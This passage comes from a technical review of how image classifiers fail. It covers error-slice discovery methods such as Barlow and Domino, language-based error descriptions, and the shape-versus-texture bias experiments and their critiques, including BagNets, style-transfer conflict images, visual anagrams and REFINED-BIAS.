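4. It fits a small decision tree, at most three levels deep, that predicts failure from rules such as "feature 1456 is below 0.36".
5. The researcher looks at the images, heatmaps and exaggerated images for the chosen feature and decides what it represents.

Barlow evaluates a group of images by its error rate, the share of the group that the model gets wrong, and its error coverage, the share of all errors that fall in the group. Error coverage, which the error ratio leaves out, keeps a rare factor from looking important just because its error rate is high. Singla and colleagues rank groups by the product of error rate and error coverage.

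In one example, a standard ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of the purses in the ImageNet training set. Barlow split the purses by how strongly they activated a feature that seems to respond to buckles. Those with weak activation had an error rate of 41.8% and accounted for 64% of the errors. They therefore made up about 47% of the purses, and the error rate on the rest was about 21%. This suggests that the model was about twice as likely to misclassify a purse without a visible buckle.

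Another example uses the model's predictions instead of the true labels. Of the images that the network classified as a Rhodesian Ridgeback, a breed of dog, 20.9% were something else. The figure was 31.8% for those images in which a feature that seems to represent a dog collar was weak. The network may have learned to associate collars with this breed.

The two cases need different fixes. Singla and colleagues consider a buckle a genuine part of a purse, but one the model relies on too much, so they suggest hiding buckles in some training images. A collar has nothing to do with a dog's breed, so they suggest adding training images of ridgebacks without collars. Barlow doesn't distinguish between the two cases, so a person has to decide which one applies.

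A person also has to work out what the feature is. In one study, crowd workers' average ratings for ease and confidence were above the midpoint for more than 800 of 1,200 features. Ten of 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft could describe the features in both groups they inspected. The other four had trouble with one group, in some cases because a feature mixed two things, such as sky and wires.

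Barlow's results are associations, as Singla and colleagues acknowledge. The features come from a different network, so the network under study might not use anything like them. Purses without a buckle may also be softer, plainer or photographed from another side. Even if the buckle matters, the tree doesn't show whether the network uses its local shape, its metallic colour or its shine.

The examples also come from the training set, because it has about 1,300 images per class. A network has been trained on those images and their labels, so its errors on them may differ from its errors on new photographs.

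### Clustering the errors

Other methods group the images first and then work out what the images in each group have in common. Researchers call a set of images that share a property a slice, and the search for slices on which a model does badly slice discovery. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the best-known methods.

Domino uses a model such as CLIP to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that images with similar content lie close together. It then sorts the images into groups. For image $i$ and group $j$, the fit depends on

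$$P(j)\,P(z_i \mid j)\,P(y_i \mid j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid j)^{\gamma}$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding, $y_i$ the true class and $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted class. If $\gamma$ is zero, the groups depend only on what the images look like. A larger $\gamma$ favours groups in which the model makes the same kind of mistake.

Domino names a group by subtracting the average embedding of the group's most common class from the average embedding of the group. For a group of misclassified bramblings in snow, this would ideally remove "brambling" and leave something close to "snow". Since CLIP places text in the same space as images, Domino can then search thousands of phrases for the one closest to the result.

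Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with a known weakness, spanning photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some cases used real classifiers, and others used simulated ones that made errors in a chosen pattern. Domino found the weakness in 36% of the cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. On photographs, its first choice of name was correct for 35% to 41% of the groups, depending on the kind of weakness, and its first ten choices included the correct name for about half.

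These improvements are useful, but a method that misses almost two thirds of known weaknesses can't show that a model has no others. A baseline that simply split photographs by cell of the confusion matrix beat Domino's clustering at finding weaknesses caused by a misleading correlation the model had learned.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces a rival method, PlaneSpot, which looks for groups in a two-dimensional map of the images. The team also trained models on synthetic pictures with known blind spots, and found that success in finding them depends on, among other things, how many blind spots a model has and which features define them.

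### Whether the groups help people

A group of misclassified images is useful only if someone can draw the right conclusion from it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether 15 computer science students could do this. The model was a small ResNet that detected objects such as giraffes, trains and broccoli in everyday photographs. Each student looked at twelve groups of 20 images and wrote down where the model seemed to fail. Each group came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random draw of the model's mistakes, and the students did not know which.

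The researchers then gathered images that matched each description and checked whether the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the class. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. The descriptions were correct for 73% of the Domino groups, 49% of the PlaneSpot groups and 35% of the random ones. Only the difference between Domino and the random groups was statistically significant.

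More surprisingly, descriptions that fitted most of a group's images were no more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the tools look for errors. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 20 pictures of bramblings in snow but gets another 200 right. A tool that collects the 20 mistakes will produce a consistent group, and people who see it are likely to blame the snow, even though the classifier usually gets snowy pictures right.

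People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students looked at each group, and all three gave the same explanation for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. They agreed, for example, that the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza. For 30%, each student gave a different explanation.

The obvious remedy is to check each description against all the images that fit it, including those the model got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that tries to find every example that meets a description. Its developers see slice discovery as a way to generate hypotheses that SemSlicer can help to check.

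Johnson and colleagues' finding that convincing groups can mislead also affects how to read newer benchmarks. For example, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) introduces a measure of how coherent a group is and reports that its method usually beats Domino and PlaneSpot on a public collection of 886 test cases. The cases have known weaknesses, so the comparison gives evidence of how well the methods find them. However, greater coherence alone would not make people's explanations more accurate.

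### Error groups described in words

Recent methods rely more on language models, which can describe a classifier's weakness in a full sentence instead of choosing tags from a list. In *LADDER* (2024), a language model reads captions or radiology reports and looks for statements linked to the classifier's errors. In one synthetic dataset, every training image of a class had a yellow box to the left of a red box, and the classifier did badly on test images without that arrangement. Tags such as "yellow box" and "red box" would miss this, because both boxes can be present in the wrong order.

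Language can also reveal combinations of features that cause mistakes. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) tests a classifier with written descriptions instead of images, which is possible when the classifier works on embeddings shared by text and images. One classifier tested this way did badly on green triangles and orange squares. Neither colour nor shape alone describes that failure, and the *ImageNet-X* labels would miss it because they keep only one top factor. The paper also points out that written descriptions can cover pictures missing from the dataset, whereas Domino can find only groups that are present in the test images.

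*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) combines clustering with a language model to look for weaknesses in military image classifiers. The method subtracts the average embedding of each class, clusters what is left, and shows ten images from each cluster to GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts pictures. The model lists five things the images have in common, in order of importance. In one cluster of dog photographs, these included furniture, lying down and indoors. The clusters include correct as well as incorrect predictions, so the researchers can calculate an error rate for each.

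Alblas and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 93 dog breeds, after adding artificial problems such as rain, snow and motion blur to some of the images, and it identified these problems. It worked less well on military vehicles, where different clusters received overlapping descriptions. They suggest this may be because models such as CLIP have seen few military images and because the vehicles appear in a narrow range of surroundings. They conclude that the method could speed up human inspection but can't yet replace it.

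The method is also a poor fit for questions about an object's texture, shape or colour, because Alblas and colleagues subtract the class average to shift attention from the object to its surroundings. The descriptions could still include an unusual coat, but they are more likely to include background objects such as a sofa.

*GH-ESD* (2025) comes closer to analysing the object itself by combining a language model's guesses about likely failures with descriptions of separate image regions. But it works on systems that locate or outline objects, so its results don't directly apply to classifiers.

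Even a good description is only a hypothesis about what the misclassified images have in common. The AI agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) tests such hypotheses. It can look up the 15 ImageNet images that a classifier scores highest, generate new images from a written prompt, and edit an existing image to see whether the score changes. To test whether a classifier depends on a dog's collar, for example, it can request an image of the same dog without the collar. The image editor may change other things too, but the edit still tests what the classifier uses, which a tag or a cluster can't do.

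## Testing shape against texture with conflicting images

To find out which features a classifier uses, researchers have to change the images. The best-known method is to give an object the texture of something else and see whether the network's label matches the object's shape or the new texture. The main experiments date from 2018 and 2019, when researchers disagreed about whether CNNs recognise objects by shape at all.

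Most people had assumed that image classifiers recognise objects by shape. On the usual account, which Geirhos and colleagues call the shape hypothesis, early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers combine the parts into a car. The evidence was mixed. Pictures of what the later layers respond to often showed object parts, and in 2016 Kubilius and colleagues found that networks could classify about 40% of plain silhouettes. But networks did badly on sketches, which keep an object's shape and lose its texture, and they did better than chance on photographs from which researchers had removed the object.

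### Silhouettes, outlines and scrambled shapes

Baker and colleagues ran five experiments on VGG-19, a nineteen-layer relative of VGG-16. In some, they also tested AlexNet, the eight-layer network that made CNNs popular in 2012.

The researchers first filled each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball or a camel with zebra stripes. VGG-19's top answer matched the shape for 5 images, the texture for 4 and neither for the other 31. It classified an aeroplane covered in otter fur as a hatchet, with "nail" and "hook" as its next answers. When the researchers compared only the two relevant classes, VGG-19 gave the texture class a higher probability in 23 images and the shape class a higher probability in 17. The shape class was more probable for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals.

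Baker and colleagues suggest several reasons for this difference. A sofa can have any upholstery, so a network may learn to discount the texture of manufactured objects. Animals bend, so their outlines vary between photographs. Or the network may use only local shape, which is enough to pick out the claw of a hammer but doesn't help much in telling four-legged animals apart.

The next experiments removed the misleading textures. Neither network's top answer was correct for any of 20 glass figurines or 40 outline drawings, all of which people recognised easily. VGG-19 had the right class among its top five answers for two of the figurines and two of the outlines. It did much better on 40 black silhouettes, with the right class in its top five for 20 of them. To check that the silhouettes didn't just show easier objects, the researchers traced their outlines and tested those, and the number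 dropped from 20 to 3. A silhouette and its outline have the same global shape, so a network that relied on global shape should have done about equally well on both. VGG-19 had "envelope" among its top five answers for 19 of the original 40 outline drawings, probably because a white envelope with writing on it also has thin dark lines on white.

The last experiment tested local against global shape directly, using silhouettes of a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. VGG-19 ranked the correct class in its top five for all six. The researchers then made two altered versions of each silhouette. In one version, they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local contours. In the other, they kept the overall shape but gave it a saw-tooth edge.

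| Version | VGG-19: right class in top five | People: correct after one second | People: correct with unlimited time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% | 37% |
| Saw-tooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks use the relations between nearby edges and have no access to global shape. The evidence that the networks use local edges is good, but the claim about global shape is harder to establish with six silhouettes. Rearranging the parts also had some effect, since the correct class had on average 2.26 times the probability when the silhouette was intact. Besides removing the original contours, the saw-tooth edge may have looked like fur, since VGG-19 often classified these silhouettes as poodles or other curly-haired dogs.

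### Classifying from small patches

If networks can do without global shape, how accurate could a classifier be that never sees it? Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built one to find out. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which most of the 3-by-3 filters have become single-pixel ones, so that even the last layer sees only a small square of the image at a time. The network scores every patch separately for every class and averages the scores:

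$$z_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} e_c(p)$$

Here $e_c(p)$ is the evidence for class $c$ in patch $p$, and $N$ is the number of patches. A softmax turns the averages into probabilities. The average does not depend on where the patches are, so a picture of five loose wheels could get a higher score for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

The table gives top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five most probable. The figures for the smallest patches and for the ordinary ResNet-50 come from Geirhos and colleagues, who tested the same networks.

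| Network | Patch size in pixels | Share of a 224-by-224 image | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 0.6% | 80.5% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 2.2% | 87.6% |
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 100% | 92.9% |

BagNet-17 is about as accurate as AlexNet. So a network can classify most ImageNet photographs without using how the parts of an object fit together, and training on ImageNet only weakly favours learning this.

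Whether ordinary CNNs work like BagNets seems to depend on the network. VGG-16 comes close. Its class scores have a correlation of 0.88 with those of BagNet-33. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images using the texture method of Gatys and colleagues, which discards the layout, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. This result is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the method builds its images from the responses of a VGG network. The method is known not to work with ResNets.

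Another test relies on patches contributing independently to a BagNet's score, so that hiding several well-separated patches lowers the score by the sum of the drops from hiding each one alone. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks. Those networks must combine some information from distant parts of the image, but they still depend heavily on the same places as BagNets. When Brendel and Bethge hid the 100 small squares that BagNet-33 weighted most, which covered about an eighth of the image, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to 29%.

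A patch can contain local shape as well as texture. BagNets recognise flamingos by their beaks. They recognise tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch to be photographed. Beaks and fingers have local shape, at least by Kim and colleagues' definition. BagNets are therefore evidence that local features are enough for most of ImageNet, but not that texture alone is enough.

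### Making an image with two answers

Geirhos and colleagues wanted to compare texture with global shape more directly. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, both spread evenly over 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle, chair and truck. The CNNs did well on both sets and on greyscale versions of the objects. They did worse on silhouettes and worse still on line drawings, but the researchers point out that this might only show that CNNs perform badly on unfamiliar kinds of picture. The researchers therefore needed more natural-looking images in which texture and shape conflicted.

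They made these with style transfer, a method that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, had developed for redrawing photographs in the manner of famous paintings. To put elephant skin on a cat, it works roughly as follows:

1. Run the photograph of the cat through a VGG network and record the filter responses $P$ in one of the later layers. These responses preserve the objects and their arrangement but not the exact pixels.
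2. Run the picture of elephant skin through the same network and record the correlations $A^l$ between filters in several layers $l$. These preserve the texture but not the layout.
3. Start a new image from random noise, run it through the network, and compute its own responses $F$ and correlations $G^l$.
4. Measure how far the new image is from both targets:

$$L = \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{i,k}(F_{ik}-P_{ik})^2 + \beta\sum_l \frac{w_l}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}(G^l_{ij}-A^l_{ij})^2$$

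5. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces $L$, and repeat until the image stops improving.

In the formula, $N_l$ is the number of filters in layer $l$, $M_l$ is the number of positions, and $w_l$ is the weight given to that layer. The ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ sets the balance between the cat and the skin. Usually no image matches both targets exactly, and Gatys and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't completely separate content from style. The resulting image may therefore keep some of the cat's own surface or lose some of its outline, and this later became one of the main objections to the experiment.

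Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 256 combinations of a shape category and a texture category, or 1,280 in all. They excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture, because these contain no conflict. This left 1,200 images for the analysis.

### People and networks on the same images

The full study had nine experiments, most of them controls or comparisons, with 97 people and 48,560 trials. Ten people took the main conflict test, each viewing all 1,280 images. Each image appeared briefly, followed by visual noise to limit further processing. The person then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The paper gives the viewing time as 300 milliseconds in one place and 200 in another, but only the shorter time fits the reported 47 minutes per session. The instructions did not mention shape or texture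 and stated that there was no right or wrong answer.

The networks classified the same images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the researchers converted the answers to the 16 categories, so "tabby cat" became "cat". The table includes only images for which the answer matched either the shape or the texture.

| Who classified the images | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
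|---|---:|---:|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Another ten people were told to ignore the shape and choose the texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues also found the preference for texture beyond these four networks, in much deeper, wider and smaller ones, and in one trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs from ImageNet.

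In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the outline of an object instead of using style transfer, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker. Baker and colleagues had used the same kind of image and found almost no preference between shape and texture. Geirhos and colleagues think these images are harder to interpret because they don't separate shape from texture clearly. That may be right, but the size of the preference, and perhaps more than its size, still depends partly on how the conflicting images are made.

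### What the shape-bias score counts

The percentages in the "shape" column are known as shape bias. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) still uses the measure, which is a simple fraction:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{S}{S + T}$$

Here $S$ is the number of conflict images that the model puts in the shape's category, and $T$ is the number that it puts in the texture's. A cat with elephant skin adds to $S$ if the answer is "cat" and to $T$ if it is "elephant". If the answer is "dog", the image counts toward neither.

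Many images drop out. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, report both kinds of answer as a share of all 1,200 images. Their standard ResNet-50 chose the shape for 11.7% and the texture for 48.4%. In whole images, that is:

| Answer | Images |
|---|---:|
| The shape's category | 140 |
| The texture's category | 581 |
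| Some other category | 479 |

The shape bias is 140 / (140 + 581), or about 19%. This calculation leaves out the 40% of images for which the network chose neither the shape nor the texture, so the network chose the texture for fewer than 81% of all the images.

A model's shape bias can therefore rise without the model getting any better at recognising shapes. Hermann and colleagues found something close to this when they compared two ResNet-50s, one that had learned its features by predicting how far each picture had been rotated and one that had learned them from class labels. The rotation model's shape bias was 32.3%, against 21.9% for the other, but it chose the shape for only 14.2% of the images, against 13.5%. Almost all of the difference in bias came from texture answers, which the rotation model gave for 29.8% of the images and the other model for 48.2%. The rotation model classified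 56% of the images by neither shape nor texture, against 38% for the other.

When few answers match either category, the shape-bias score can indicate the wrong preference. On Baker and colleagues' 40 filled silhouettes, VGG-19's top answer matched the shape five times and the texture four times, which would give a shape bias of 56%. But the texture's class had a higher probability than the shape's in 23 of the 40 images.

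The scores also vary from one study to another. Hermann and colleagues measured 28.2% for AlexNet and 11.2% for VGG-16, while Geirhos and colleagues measured 42.9% and 17.2%. The two teams used separately trained copies of the networks. Averaging methods add to the variation, since some researchers pool all the images and others, including the 2025 work on the "visual diet", take the median of the scores for each category. A difference of a few points between models from different papers probably means very little.

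### Where the preference comes from

A preference for texture could come from the design of CNNs, which process images through small filters, or from the photographs they learn from. Hermann and colleagues tested the design first by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on conflicting images, sometimes with the shape as the correct answer and sometimes with the texture. If the design favoured texture, the networks should have learned texture faster or better than shape.

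The cleanest test used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a different, large letter. A large H made of small Ts has the shape H and the texture T. Naming the large letter and naming the small ones involve the same 26 letters and are equally solvable in principle, which may not be true of the equivalent tasks with images made by style transfer. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training to do so. Baker and colleagues had suspected that CNNs wouldn't learn to classify by global shape alone even with special training. This result is evidence against their suspicion, although letters are far simpler shapes than animals.

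Hermann and colleagues then looked for shape information inside networks trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. They froze each network and trained a linear classifier to predict the shape or the texture of the conflict images from the responses of one of its layers. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

| Layer | Shape predicted correctly | Texture predicted correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
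| AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50, before the final averaging | 66.2% | 80.9% |

Both networks thus carry much information about shape that hardly affects their answers, which is what Baker and colleagues meant by the latency problem. Some of this information disappears in the last few steps. In ResNet-50, the accuracy for shape falls when the network averages its responses over all positions, as one would expect if some of the information depends on position. However, "shape" here means whatever remains of the original object after style transfer, including local shape, so the linear classifier may have recognised a cat from its ears without using the whole outline.

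If CNNs can learn shape and do retain it, the likeliest source of the preference is the training data, including the way that programs alter the images during training. Standard training shows the network random crops, some as small as 8% of the photograph. A small crop often cuts off most of an animal's outline but leaves plenty of fur. When Hermann and colleagues took crops from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and the three other networks they tried moved in the same direction. Randomly distorting the colours or blurring the images also raised it, to about 25% in each case. Combining such changes had a much larger effect:

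| Training of ResNet-50 (each row adds to the one above) | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 44.4% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 40.2% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations to more of the images | 33.3% | 27.1% | 39.6% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
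| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 38.4% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Here the score rose because the network chose the shape more often, over three times as often by the end. The share of images it classified by neither shape nor texture hardly changed. Geirhos and colleagues also produced a preference for shape by training on images redrawn in the style of paintings.

The training objective and the architecture mattered less. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 37.0%, but ordinary training on the same alterations gave 40.4%. Replacing ResNet-50's convolutions with attention, the mechanism behind transformers, left the score almost unchanged (20.2% against 23.2%). Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%. Every objective and architecture that Hermann and colleagues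 tested produced models that preferred texture, unless the training images were also altered.

The four networks that Geirhos and colleagues compared with people date from 2012 to 2015, so their scores shouldn't be read as estimates for current models. Vishniakov and colleagues found more shape answers from vision transformers than from a modern CNN. Kim and colleagues used the original test on OpenCLIP models, which learn from captions as CLIP does, and found no clear preference for shape. They consistently found one with their own revised test, and they regard the first result as a failure of the original test, because earlier work suggests that this kind of training encourages the use of shape.

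### From a preference to a mistake

The conflict experiments show that many CNNs trained on ImageNet classify by texture more often than by shape when style transfer gives an image the shape of one class and the texture of another. The experiments weren't designed to test whether texture causes the mistakes that these networks make on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues chose source images that the networks classified correctly. Also, a cat with elephant skin has no correct label, so "elephant" isn't an error in the usual sense.

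The 16 categories are also too broad to show fine-grained confusions, the most common kind of real mistake in Vasudevan and colleagues' review. If a network mistakes a brambling for a junco, the conflict test would still count its answer as correct, because both are birds. We can't tell from a preference measured on cats and elephants which difference between the two birds the network missed.

In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, when altered training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2%, its error rate on ImageNet also rose, from 23.4% to 28.9%. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that a preference for texture causes most ordinary mistakes, because weakening the preference should then reduce them. It doesn't prove that texture is helpful, since the altered training may have harmed the network in other ways, and larger crops alone can lower accuracy. On hand-drawn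 sketches of the same classes, which have little texture, the network's accuracy improved from 22.4% to 30.5%. A preference for texture may therefore matter more for mistakes on unusual images than for mistakes on photographs like those in the training set.

Brendel and Bethge come closer to explaining ordinary mistakes, because they looked at photographs that both BagNet-33 and VGG-16 had misclassified. One is labelled "cleaver", but BagNet-33 classified it as a Granny Smith apple. The patches with the most evidence for "apple" show pieces of green cucumber at the top of the picture. Since a BagNet's score is just an average over patches, these patches certainly contributed to its answer, though VGG-16 could have misclassified the photograph for another reason. Even for BagNet-33, either the green colour or the apple-like edge in those patches could have been responsible.

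## Faults in the conflict test and a repaired version

The conflict test became the standard way to compare networks' use of shape and texture, and researchers still build new versions of it. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), for example, uses one made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Critics mostly accept that the CNNs chose texture more often than shape, but they argue that this happened partly because of how Geirhos and colleagues made the images. They also argue that there are problems with the human answers and the score.

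### Shape in the texture, and texture in the background

The test assumes that style transfer takes only texture from one picture and only shape from the other. Burgert and colleagues point out that the transferred texture also carries colour and pieces of local shape, as in a picture that combines a boat with the texture of chairs. This is hard to avoid with manufactured objects, because many of their texture pictures showed the same kind of object repeated many times. A network that answers "clock" for an aeroplane with the texture of clocks may have recognised the shape of a clock.

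Kim and colleagues looked for such leaks by comparing networks' shape and texture results for each class in the conflict images with their accuracy on silhouettes (global shape) and edge drawings (local shape). The shape results correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, and the texture results also correlated with accuracy on the pictures of shape. If style transfer had separated the two features cleanly, the shape results would have correlated with both kinds of picture and the texture results with neither. The "shape" answers therefore seem to depend mostly on local shape, and some "texture" answers may depend on shape too, although these comparisons rest on only 16 classes.

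Style transfer also spreads the texture over the whole picture, while the object fills only part of it. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favours texture in any network that adds up local evidence from all positions. The effect is easiest to see in a BagNet, which averages the evidence from small patches. If a cat fills 40% of the picture and elephant skin covers all of it, about 60% of the patches contain elephant skin and no cat.

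Doshi and colleagues tested how much the background matters by using a version of the images, developed by Tartaglini and colleagues in 2022, that has no texture outside the object. Shape bias rose substantially across 86 models. The object's shape is the same in both versions, so a score that measured only the use of shape should have hardly changed. Ordinary models gained about as much from the blank background as other models had from training on photographs redrawn in the style of paintings. In the original study, that training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, but Doshi and colleagues adjust the score for accuracy, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

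A blank background also makes an object's outline easier to see, so this check can't separate the effect of less texture from the effect of a clearer shape. Either way, the score depends heavily on the choice of background, which has nothing to do with the network.

### Images that are hard to recognise

A fair conflict test needs images in which both shape and texture are recognisable. In two of Kim and colleagues' examples, elephant skin makes a keyboard unrecognisable and a texture of clocks hides a bear. No fixed setting of the style-transfer weights makes shape and texture equally clear in every image.

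When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in conflict images, the participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. CNNs did better on texture, naming it in 21% of the images and the shape in 4% when they could answer with any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Geirhos and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

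The 42% figure also suggests another explanation for why people still tended to choose the shape when Geirhos and colleagues told them to choose the texture. The researchers took this as a sign that people find shape extremely difficult to ignore. But if people can't identify most of the textures, they may have chosen the shape because it was the only thing they recognised.

The icons that people clicked in the original study were silhouettes. Burgert and colleagues suggest that this may have steered people towards shape, especially when they were unsure. Participants in their own study chose from written names, but their study had no conflict images, so it can't show how much the icons mattered. The icons could only have affected people, so they don't explain why the networks chose texture.

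### Problems with the score

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises shape or texture. Kim and colleagues give the example of one model that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right, and another that gets 80% and 20% right, both of which have a shape bias of 80%.

They also object to restricting the classes that a network can choose from. Suppose a network's three most probable answers for a cat-shaped image are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order. If the researcher considers only cats and dogs, the answer becomes "cat" and counts as a correct use of shape, although the network's real answer was "rabbit". Geirhos and colleagues were less restrictive and converted the predictions to 16 categories, but rabbits weren't among them.

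The restriction seems to have little effect on most CNNs' shape bias. Kim and colleagues report a shape bias of about 19% for ResNet-50 with all 1,000 classes and 22% with the restricted set. All but one of the other CNNs they compared also scored slightly higher for shape with the restricted set. If anything, the restriction made the networks' preference for texture look smaller.

### Testing global shape with visual anagrams

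Doshi and colleagues avoid the ratio by testing global shape without a competing texture. They make their visual anagrams, the pairs of pictures built from the same sixteen patches, with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes a little of it at a time. For a wolf and an elephant, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Start with noise, divide it into a four-by-four grid and pick a random way to rearrange the squares.
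2. Use the generator to calculate how to make the picture look more like a wolf.
3. Rearrange the squares and calculate how to make that version look more like an elephant.
4. Move the second set of changes back to the original arrangement, combine it with the first set and update the picture.
5. Repeat until the noise is gone.

The test has 72 pairs covering nine kinds of animal. If $f$ is the classifier, $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two pictures in pair $i$, and $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ are the correct answers, the score is

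$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

CSS stands for Configural Shape Score. The bracket equals 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Random guessing would get one pair in 81 right. A network that used only the contents of the patches would give the same answer for both pictures, so it would never get a pair right.

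A network could in principle get pairs right using only the small details where two patches meet, which change with the arrangement. The three BagNets can detect such details but can't relate distant parts of an image, and they got only 2, 1 and 4 of the 72 pairs right. ResNet-50 got 12. The best models were DINOv2, which is trained on images without labels, and SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, which are trained on images with text. Some of these models came close to people's scores.

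Shape bias predicted the anagram score poorly. Doshi and colleagues looked at three methods that raise shape bias: training on redrawn photographs, training on images with small harmful changes (adversarial training), and keeping only the strongest responses in each layer. None improved the anagram score by much. Across all 86 models, the correlation between shape bias and the anagram score was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

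The researchers also tested whether a good score requires combining distant parts of the picture, by limiting which patches a transformer could relate to one another. One DINOv2 model normally got 44 pairs right. Its score dropped sharply when each patch could use only patches one or two steps away, especially in the middle layers, but hardly changed when each patch could use only more distant ones. A supervised ViT that got 17 pairs right depended less on distant patches. These results are good evidence that DINOv2 recognises the anagrams by relating parts across the picture.

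The anagram score also predicted other abilities better than shape bias did. Its correlation with accuracy on noisy images was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. Its correlation with the tendency to use the object instead of its background was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias.

However, the test has only 72 pairs, so a score of 24% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The generator's prompts also specified paintings, which may give models trained on large collections of web images an advantage over those trained only on ImageNet photographs. The test also limits answers to nine animals, the kind of restriction that Kim and colleagues criticise.

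### Separate images for shape and texture

Kim and colleagues tried to repair the comparison between shape and texture with a benchmark called REFINED-BIAS, which shows one feature at a time. It covers 20 broad classes. Ten have a distinctive shape, such as clocks, hourglasses and iPods, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries, cheetahs and brain coral. Each class has 300 images, 10 from ImageNet and the rest from the web, for a total of 6,000.

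To make a shape image, a program separates the object from its background, blurs the inside to remove the texture, and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them to break up any local structure. The team then discarded faulty images by hand, but reached the same conclusions without this step.

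They tested the images on 66 people and gave conflict images to the 22 mentioned earlier. Each of the 88 participants answered 100 questions, half about shape and half about texture. The table also gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between people and is 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

| Images | Feature | Correct answers | Fleiss' kappa |
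|---|---|---:|---:|
| REFINED-BIAS | Shape | 99% | 0.98 |
| REFINED-BIAS | Texture | 87% | 0.80 |
| Conflict images | Shape | 78% | 0.73 |
| Conflict images | Texture | 42% | 0.29 |

The new images are clearly easier for people, although the first participants came from the researchers' lab and passed the survey on to people they knew. The images are also easier for CNNs, which correctly classified an average of 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images.

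### Scoring by rank

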